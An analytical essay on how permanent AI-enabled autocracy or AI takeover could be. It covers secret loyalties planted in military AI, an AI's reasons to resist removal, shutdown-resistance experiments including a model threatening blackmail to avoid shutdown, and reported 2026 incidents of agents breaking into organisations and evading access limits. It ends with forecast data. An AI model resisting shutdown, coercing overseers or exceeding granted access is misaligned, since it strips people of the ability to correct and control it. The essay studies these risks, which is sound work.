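Leaders of large projects have always had to pay or persuade many people to do the work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If AI systems could do this work, a few people could carry out plans that almost everyone else would refuse to help with.

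Those plans could include a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). 80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group could gain control of an automated army. A government might train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. Somebody might give the systems a secret loyalty, which the systems could pass on to later generations of AI they helped build. Or a group with a large lead in hacking could take over many systems at once. The force might not need to be big, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

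Automation could also weaken people's influence without a coup. Governments have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because workers pay taxes. That reason would mostly disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work. Elections might continue, but voters would have less bargaining power between one election and the next.

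80,000 Hours also gives reasons power might stay spread out. AI progress might not give any one developer a lasting lead, and competition could give many groups access to strong systems. Nearly all of today's politicians, companies and voters would lose from a takeover, so they would have reason to resist it. People planning a coup might also fear that the AI would turn on them. And a group that captured one government would still be far from controlling the world.

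### A ruler with an AI police force, army and heir

In a hypothetical case, such a group has succeeded and its leader rules a large country whose police and soldiers are AI systems. He has also named an AI as his heir, to govern as he would have wanted. The ways past autocracies have ended would change as follows.

| Way out | What AI removes | What could still end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Elite split | Ministers and generals whose support he needs | A split among the few people with access to the AI systems |
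| Military defection | Soldiers who might refuse to shoot | Hacking, a secret loyalty or a flaw shared by every unit |
| Mass protest | Police who sympathize with the crowd, and the cost of strikes | Protests that change the ruler's own mind |
| Leader's death | A human heir with different views | Drift in the AI heir, or its misreading of his wishes |
| War | Low morale and desertion | An enemy with better AI or more factories |
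| Foreign pressure | Reliance on foreign troops | Reliance on foreign chips, software or materials |
| Lost election | Officials who might count the votes honestly | A ruler who agrees to hold a fair vote and accept the result |

The changes to policing and the army matter most. In Leipzig in 1989, the security forces let the marchers pass, and people learned that protest was safe. A loyal AI police force would have stopped the march, and the people who had hidden their opposition would probably have kept hiding it. In Spain, Franco's chosen heir dismantled the regime, but an AI heir with Franco's goals would have kept it as long as those goals did not drift.

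Automated forces would also fail differently from human ones. A regime can survive some refusals from human commanders, as China's did in 1989, because others will obey. If every soldier ran the same AI model, a fault or hidden instruction could affect them all at once. Defection would probably become much rarer, but it could bring down the regime within hours. A careful ruler might use several different models to avoid this, but those models might then disagree with one another.

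The example also assumes that the ruler controls the systems. If he is wrong about their goals, he may only appear to be in charge.

### Doubts about competition and decay

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his earlier argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thought advanced technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and governments' limited knowledge of what their people are doing. He made an exception for competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

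Karnofsky suggested three ways competition might end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months early might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in science. The major powers might divide up territory in space and agree to leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. All three are possible, but none follows from AI's ability to run a police state, so they need separate evidence. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in his reasoning.

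He also pointed out that continued competition could still produce a predictable future. If societies kept fighting over resources, the most aggressive and hard-working beings might end up nearly everywhere, without anyone choosing that outcome or any need for a dictator to maintain it. Endless rivalry may therefore prevent a permanent autocracy without preserving the chance to choose a better future.

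Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) objects that living forever does not give anyone stable values or control of the world. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software decays even though it does not age. A world of competing immortals is also easy to imagine. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce a lasting takeover, the one in which a single AI system very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers that scenario unlikely.

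Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer to Hanson. Nations change largely because new people join them, and software decays mostly because the systems around it change or programmers edit it. An institution that could restore its original AI and control its surroundings would avoid much of this. But a regime that wanted to keep growing and inventing things would have to keep changing its software, so Hanson's examples still count against its permanence. His point about takeover is harder to answer, because the longest durations in *AGI and Lock-in* depend on dominance that the paper assumes without explaining.

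### Rulers who change their minds

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later share power or think hard about his values, so his takeover would not immediately settle the future. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals its founders could never revise.

A ruler whose AI army follows his current orders could still order reforms. If the army instead enforced a fixed goal, it would have to disobey him if he changed his mind. Rulers usually want to be obeyed, so many dictators would hesitate to build such an army. The danger of permanence may therefore be greatest when the ruler dies or fears losing control, since a fixed goal then begins to look attractive.

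A society stays open only if it keeps choosing to, because a single decision to lock in its values might be permanent. If an open-minded ruler had a 1% chance per decade of making that decision, he would have about a 63% chance of making it within a thousand years. People could also deliberately make themselves unable to reconsider their beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who uses future technology to become permanently certain of his faith.

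Reflection might also lead different rulers to similar values. If so, it would matter less who won power, and a permanent regime might not be a bad one. Finnveden and colleagues write that if every institution that pursued philosophy ended up behaving in much the same way, their claim that many different values could last would apply only to institutions that refused to pursue philosophy.

Dictators seem especially likely to refuse to reflect carefully on their moral views. Moral arguments often make progress because people have to defend their views to others who disagree, and a dictator can avoid such people. MacAskill adds that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic. Even if careful reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views, that would not help people whose ruler never reflects.

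### One country or the whole world

A world autocracy, once established, would be easier to make permanent than a national one because it would have no outside rivals. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose autocracies end at a rate of 3% a year, and outside forces cause half of those endings. If AI removed nine-tenths of the internal causes and none of the external ones, the rate for a national autocracy would fall to 1.65%, a half-life of about 42 years. The rate for a world autocracy would be 0.15%, giving it a half-life of about 460 years and a 22% chance of lasting a thousand years. However, a world government could split into rival states, which would bring the external causes back.

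AI might protect national regimes from outsiders too, as nuclear weapons already protect North Korea. If technology strongly favoured defenders everywhere, autocracies and democracies could coexist indefinitely. MacAskill thinks a country could permanently lock in its institutions if it kept a stable share of world power. 80,000 Hours suggests that entrenchment in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, since autocracies are common and no world government has ever existed.

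A permanent national autocracy could be as bad as a global one for the people living under it. But it would leave other countries free to try something better, and some of its people might escape to them. The Cato Institute makes this point against world government, under which people could not "vote with their feet". Other countries could also keep looking for flaws in the regime's AI systems long after its own citizens had lost the means to.

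Fear of other catastrophes could push governments towards a global regime. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. A world body able to stop anyone from making an engineered pathogen would need some of the same surveillance and force that a dominant institution would use to stay in power. Governments could reduce that danger by keeping the body's inspectors and weapons under the control of several countries, any of which could withdraw them. But a country that withdrew them might be the one planning to make the pathogen.

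## Arguments and tests: could an AI takeover be reversed?

Even an automated dictatorship could end if its human ruler changed his mind or gave a disastrous order. If AI systems took power for themselves, there would be no such ruler. The argument that nobody could undo such a takeover starts from the claim that an AI system with lasting goals has a reason to prevent its own removal, since it could not pursue those goals afterward. It could also copy itself to many places, so destroying one machine would achieve little. And it could study each attempt to remove it and prepare for the next.

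A pathogen also copies itself, but it may become milder as it spreads, as the myxoma virus did in rabbits. An AI system trying to keep power would have no such reason to become less harmful as it faced fewer opponents.

Whether a takeover could be reversed depends most on the AI system's ability to respond. Suppose people try repeatedly to remove the system, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Over 20 attempts, they would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the system learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, their chance of ever succeeding would be only about 19%, however many times they tried. This argument assumes that the system would learn faster than its opponents, who also learn from failure. That seems likely for a system far more capable than people, but much less clear for one of roughly human ability.

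### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, a team of three at RAND studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for any such plan to work. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, as in Rodriguez's worst case. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

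The team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, or by industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. Neither could happen by accident. Some communities would isolate themselves from a disease, and the AI system would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Vermeer concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need the last because some people would survive even a collapse of society, and it would have to keep attacking them.

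Scattered survivors are less likely to outlast a sustained attack than a single disaster. If they lived in 800 groups, some would almost certainly survive a single disaster that struck each group independently. But if an attacker had a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying each group, only one group would remain on average after about 130 years, and the chance that any remained after 200 years would be about 3%. To hold out, the survivors would have to found new groups at least as fast as they lost old ones. Terrorists who released a pathogen probably could not keep up such an attack after a collapse.

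RAND's findings are most reassuring about an AI system that has to kill people before it controls them. In the discussion of *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, one participant notes that an AI system already in control would not need to hurry and could take billions of years. It would also no longer have to hide. Causing extinction may therefore be quite easy after a takeover, even if it is a difficult way to take over.

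### Removing an AI system that has spread

If a hostile AI system had copied itself around the world, governments would have few good ways to remove it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options that the United States might use quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI programs built to hunt the rogue one.

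A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field inside tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

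Shutting down the internet would be slow and probably incomplete because it has so many redundant connections. Programs that hunt other programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres, which might be enough if the AI had not yet spread.

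An electromagnetic pulse would also damage power grids, and the resulting loss of industry could cause widespread hunger. A government might still use one, because people can recover from a collapse but perhaps not from a takeover. That choice makes sense only if the pulse is likely enough to work. Suppose a rogue AI system has a 50% chance of gaining permanent control if nobody uses the pulse, and a 90% chance if people use it and fail, since they would have crippled their own defences. The pulse then reduces the risk of permanent AI control only if its chance of working is above about 44%.

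Governments would also need to know what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that used a "robot insurgency" scenario. Participants' priorities included the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

### Which outcomes leave a way back

"AI takeover" covers outcomes that differ greatly in how reversible they are. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates extinction and near-extinction from two kinds of subjection: loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, and mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of personal freedom. The paper doesn't count a mere loss of control as a failure to survive. Such a loss would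 still be a lock-in if it never ended, because people could not choose a different government.

| Outcome | Is there a way back? |
|---|---|
| Extinction | None for humanity |
| Survival under AI rule | Only if the AI system weakens, changes its goals or gives up power |
| Gradual loss of influence | Probably, while economies and states still depend on people |
| Failed or partial attempt | Yes, if people can find and remove every dangerous copy |

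The argument from adversarial persistence matters most if people survive under AI rule. As under an automated dictatorship, they could not bring down their rulers by striking or refusing to fight. The AI system's goals might still drift, or its copies might turn on one another, but people could not count on benefiting from either.

A partial takeover attempt offers more hope of reversal because the AI system would still depend on electricity, chips and repairs that people supply. The system might also reveal its aims before it could defend itself.

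People could gradually lose influence without a hostile AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI replaced most workers, companies and governments would have less reason to provide what people want.

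Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of this loss. In the milder form, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford necessities. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and rich AI companies could spend money to influence voters and laws. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

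The argument that a gradual AI takeover would be irreversible rests on competition. Nobody has to plan to keep people powerless, but any company or country that tries to return power to people falls behind those that don't. If the leading powers agreed to slow down together, they could remove much of that pressure, and no hostile planner would be working to prevent the agreement. This kind of takeover therefore seems easier to reverse than other kinds while governments still answer to their citizens. It is also easier to miss, because there may be no single event that prompts people to act.

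Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including the feedback that makes the problem worse but not the feedback that could slow it down, such as protest, political movements and conflict over new technology. People act on what they expect AI to do as well as on what it has done. A false rumour can start a run that ruins a bank, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause an upheaval long before AI was capable of taking control.

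His objection is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but it applies only for a limited time. Workers and voters have won past conflicts over technology while employers and governments still needed them. If they mobilized only after AI had taken over most work and policing, they would have much less bargaining power. Conflict could also make matters worse, for instance if rival governments responded by building military AI faster.

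### Are early failures easier to survive?

If an AI system is going to fail badly, it might be better for it to fail while it is still weak. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue this in *AI Safety* with the example of a climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would only make her fall worse, because she would climb higher before she fell. They argue that safety measures that merely delay the first AI disaster could do harm in the same way, because the system would be more powerful when it failed.

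They offer this as a puzzle and accept that the conclusion is highly implausible, but find the argument hard to refute. One reply is that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. They answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control while destruction does not. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems were powerful enough.

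Weaker systems plausibly do less damage, which supports the idea that people could recover from early failures. The case against safety measures is much weaker, because it assumes that a failure is certain. Suppose a failure today has a 1% chance of being permanent, and that chance doubles every year. A measure that delays the first failure by three years raises the chance that it is permanent to 8%. But if the measure also makes a failure less than one-eighth as likely, the total risk of a permanent failure falls.

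People might also learn from the first disaster. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that if their reasoning holds for one attempt to build powerful AI, it holds for every later attempt too. That does not follow if the first failure persuades people to stop, and they admit that they have no decisive answer to this. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Goldstein suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. *AI Safety* defines a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, so such accidents would be a terrible way to win that support. Governments might also react to a disaster by racing in secret, as in Barak's scenario.

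### Do AI systems resist shutdown?

The argument from adversarial persistence predicts that AI systems will resist attempts to switch them off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that its supporters have left out several steps. Staying switched on helps with many individual goals, but an AI system may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. If it cares at all about human welfare, a catastrophe would defeat some of its own aims. The argument works only if the AI system gives human welfare little or no weight, which does not follow from the fact that survival is useful.

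In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a formal version of this argument. He considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. He proved that, under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed.

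Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Thornley's result assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about whether it interfered. Developers might avoid this result by training agents to care about the interference itself, though nobody knows whether that training would hold in a system much more capable than today's.

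In experiments, some models have resisted being shut down. In one fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. In the most comprehensive study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers asked the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. The most forceful instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

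Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared once the models were told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. This suggests that many of the models were finishing their assigned task without recognizing that the shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little evidence that they would do so when resisting would cause an existential catastrophe.

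*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) made a small model choose between staying on and stopping in invented situations. It likewise warns that choosing to stay on does not show that the model has any objective of preserving itself. It also cites a 2023 study in which larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and more recent work on models that act to preserve other models. If AI systems protected one another, operators could not rely on one to report or stop another.

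An AI system can be hard to switch off without having a survival instinct, because it may keep working to finish its task. But a permanent takeover would require much more. A model that ignores a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems has a goal that ends with the last problem. The experiments do not test whether any AI system would pursue a goal for years, or could defend itself against people determined to stop it.

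### The incidents of 2026

AI agents also caused real break-ins in 2026. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack did not ruin Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

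Anthropic took longer to disclose some of its incidents. On 30 July it revealed that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent evaded limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. Its summer pause had not prevented the new incident, so the company had at best learned incompletely from failure.

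People contained these incidents with advantages they would lack in a real takeover. The companies owned the computers running the agents and could turn them off. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, so the agents had little reason to hide copies of themselves or prepare for a counter-attack. Everyone else's computers, power and communications still worked. Public incidents also include only those that somebody noticed, so they might not include any by a system that is good at hiding.

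The delays are more worrying than the damage. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. A system that doubled its copies daily would have had 128 times as many by then. No agent in these incidents is known to have spread like that, but a response that takes a week is adequate only if the system doesn't use that time to spread.

### Takeover by AI or by people

An AI takeover might be harder to reverse than a human one without being worse. Tom Davidson argued in "Human Takeover Might Be Worse Than AI Takeover" (2025) that AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than most people do, because developers train them to be honest and helpful, while people have often gained from selfishness and cruelty. An AI takeover would suggest that this training had failed, which makes the comparison less favourable to AI. But people who seize absolute power are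 also likely to be worse than average.

Davidson's comparison depends on which kind of failure causes the takeover. An AI system that kept most of the values its developers intended might govern better than a vengeful dictator. An AI system with goals unrelated to the welfare of any living thing could be much worse, because most dictators want at least some people to have good lives. Rule by a human is also more likely to be reversible, since the ruler may grow old, quarrel with his allies or reconsider.

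In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill points out that AI takeover differs from other causes of extinction because civilization would continue under the AI systems. The long-run harm therefore depends on what that civilization valued. If it was half as good as the one people would have built, half the value of the future would be lost, and if it was full of suffering, the outcome would be worse than no civilization at all.

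Nobody knows whether such AI systems would be conscious, or whether their lives would go well. Someone who thinks they could flourish has reason to fear permanent AI rule less than permanent rule by a cruel human. But even a flourishing AI civilization would not make up for the harm to the people it had killed or subjugated, and many people would object to losing control of their future even if their AI successors lived well.

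## Forecasts: what experts expect to be permanent

Some forecasters have estimated both the probability of a given kind of catastrophe and the probability of extinction from it. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of such catastrophes that they expect to kill nearly everyone. If the asymmetry is real, that share should be higher for AI than for engineered pathogens.

The most useful figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the next year or two. Rose Hadshar reported the forecasts about AI, and Bridget Williams reported those about pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10%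 of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
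| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

The superforecasters' answers fit the asymmetry well, since they imply that an AI catastrophe is about 14 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to end in extinction. The experts' answers imply that an AI catastrophe is slightly less likely than an engineered pandemic to end that way. The experts still rated extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, but only because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to happen.

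The experts' 33% for engineered pathogens is weak evidence. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so each median is one person's answer. The organizers asked for no written reasons on these questions, because they feared that discussion would produce dangerous ideas, so nobody can check the reasoning. The experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, though they may have had accidents or later decades in mind when they gave the 33%. Williams also suggests that they were thinking of a pathogen released by an AI system, or that they had not connected their overall estimates to any particular route.

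The superforecasters' 1.3% is not very reliable either. During the tournament, their median forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. Some of them had dropped out by the end, which may explain part of the change. All these forecasts also predate the December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, and most of the superforecasters had probably never considered a microbe that could persist without human hosts.

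Both groups also made AI forecasts for earlier dates. The superforecasters' ratio was 1% for catastrophes by 2030 and 4% for catastrophes by 2050, while the AI experts' ratios were 6% and 22%. Both groups therefore seem to have expected early AI catastrophes to be easier to survive than later ones, which is consistent with the argument about failing while AI is still weak.

Each of these ratios divides one median by another, and the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' own ratios. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 20%, and extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 2%. Their own ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50%, 2% and 10%, with a median of 10%. Dividing the median for extinction (1%) by the median for catastrophe (5%) gives 20%, twice that. An error of this size could easily reverse the experts' ranking of AI and pathogens, but it would not close the superforecasters'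 fourteenfold gap.

### What extinction questions leave out

A pandemic that left only 20,000 people alive would not have counted as extinction in the tournament, although Rodriguez thought the species might well die out from numbers that low. This omission is more serious for AI, because neither an AI takeover that left most people alive nor a permanent dictatorship would have counted even as a catastrophe.

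Suppose a superforecaster who gave the median answers also saw a 1% chance of a permanent AI takeover with few deaths. Counting that outcome would raise the total chance of an AI disaster to 3.13% and the chance of a permanent one to 1.38%, so the share of AI disasters that are permanent would rise from 18% to 44%. The tournament's figures therefore probably understate the share of AI disasters that its participants would expect to be permanent.

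Estimates that cover loss of control tend to give higher ratios. In the figures Hadshar takes from Carlsmith's report, there is about a 14% chance that by 2070 AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, and a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. By these figures, more than a third of such events would be irrecoverable, even though a trillion dollars of damage is a much milder threshold than the death of 10% of humanity.

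People who have debated the question at length still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This gap of more than 160-fold is far larger than any difference between the ratios for AI and pathogens.

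### Newer forecasts

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It later asked them when AGI will arrive, and repeated a question from the first survey about how AI will affect human society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Answers about 2040 are weak evidence about permanence, because an ordinary dictatorship could easily last until then.

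The panel has since answered questions closer to the asymmetry. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of humanity, both from any cause and directly because of AI, and also asked about democratic backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. Unlike the 2022 extinction questions, these cover politics as well as deaths. But countries often recover from democratic backsliding, and humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, so a forecast of either is not a forecast of permanent loss.

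### Estimates for permanent autocracy

The best-known estimates for permanent autocracy come from individuals. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that he would lower this estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government. His forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the world unites politically, and less on technology. Cheap genetic screening for personality would change it only to 3% if parents could choose freely, or to 10% under extensive government regulation.

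Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The first published version put the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts forever at about 1 in 30,000. Readers thought this much too low. One asked why the regime had to be totalitarian already when it gained its advantage in AI, since a democracy or even a company could become totalitarian afterwards. 80,000 Hours then revised the profile, and the new estimate, which covers roughly the next century, is about a hundred times higher. The last two rows of the table show how the new estimate changes if only the third factor changes.

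| Version | First step | Second step | Third step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AI gives someone a decisive edge: 10% | A totalitarian state has that edge: 3% | It entrenches its rule forever: 1% | 0.003% |
| Revised | Technology makes entrenchment possible: 25% | Someone tries it: 25% | They overcome their rivals and succeed: 5% | 0.3% |
| Revised, with a lower chance of success | 25% | 25% | 1% | 0.06% |
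| Revised, with a higher chance of success | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.1% |

Few people could confidently say whether the third factor should be 1% or 50%, yet the choice changes the result fiftyfold. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* explains that the figure is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. If governments relaxed because of the low estimate, it would become too low.

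Clare's original numbers are also evidence against the permanence premise. They imply that only 1% of totalitarian regimes with a decisive advantage in AI would last forever, slightly below the superforecasters' 1.3% for engineered pathogens. An AI-enforced autocracy would then be no more likely to be irrecoverable than a catastrophic pandemic. The revised 5% covers both overcoming rivals and entrenching the regime, so a regime that had already overcome its rivals would have at least a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and perhaps a much higher one. That would make it at least several times as likely as a catastrophic pandemic to be irrecoverable.

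Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries. If the yearly chance were constant, that would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's revised 0.3%. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile said Caplan's figure was much too high for perpetual totalitarianism, but his estimate only required the regime to last a thousand years.

David Althaus, who has studied the dangers of malevolent leaders, responded to the original estimate by arguing that Clare was asking about too narrow an outcome. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but thought it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of it and cause vast suffering indefinitely. Clare had argued that other countries would have strong reasons to stop a dictator who sought permanent power, but Althaus pointed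 out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War.

Althaus guessed that autocracies produce 20–25% of world output, and suggested that a naive projection would give them a similar share of the future. That projection assumes that none of them liberalizes, which seems unlikely given how often autocracies have ended. But he is right on his main point, that a regime ruling one large country only has to hold off its rivals, which is easier than conquering them. Clare's third step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, so it leaves out most of the outcomes that worry Althaus.

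### Broader estimates from Ord and MacAskill

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put AI at 10%, engineered pandemics at 3.3%, nuclear war at 0.1% and natural pandemics at 0.01%. These estimates cover every kind of permanent loss, not only extinction, so they fit the asymmetry better than the tournament's questions do. But he didn't separately estimate how likely each catastrophe was to happen and how likely it was to be permanent. So we can't tell from his ranking of AI above pandemics whether he thought AI disasters were harder to recover from or simply more likely.

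MacAskill's estimate covers a much wider range of outcomes. Writing for Forethought in August 2025, he expected the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds. An event that settled which it will be would remove all the variance, so a one-third chance of one would reduce the expected variance by a third. An event that was sure to happen and shifted the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21% would have about the same effect.

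Most of the reduction that MacAskill expects would come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Besides permanent dictatorship, he counts decisions about who owns distant star systems, treaties that AI enforces, and the values people give to new AI minds, and some of these could turn out well. His estimate therefore does not imply that he thinks permanent dictatorship is likely, and it can be much higher than Clare's without contradicting it. The one-third also seems to be a personal judgement, since he describes several ways the future could become settled but does not calculate the figure from them.

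### How reliable these forecasts are

No forecaster has a track record on permanent outcomes, because a prediction that a regime will last a thousand years takes that long to confirm, and no one would survive extinction to score a forecast of it. The best available substitute is accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk, so these results don't show which group's ratios deserve more trust.

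Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Progress could speed up further. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some experts believe that using AI to develop better AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

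Faster AI progress should probably raise the estimates for AI risk. After the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without that condition. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. But faster progress could also help people make weapons sooner, so it is a reason to think both kinds of disaster are more likely, and only weak evidence about which would be harder to recover from.

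The participants were also an unusual group. The institute recruited some experts because they already studied existential risk. The effective altruism movement has long promoted work on these dangers, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts who stayed may have been more open than their colleagues to unfamiliar arguments about extinction.

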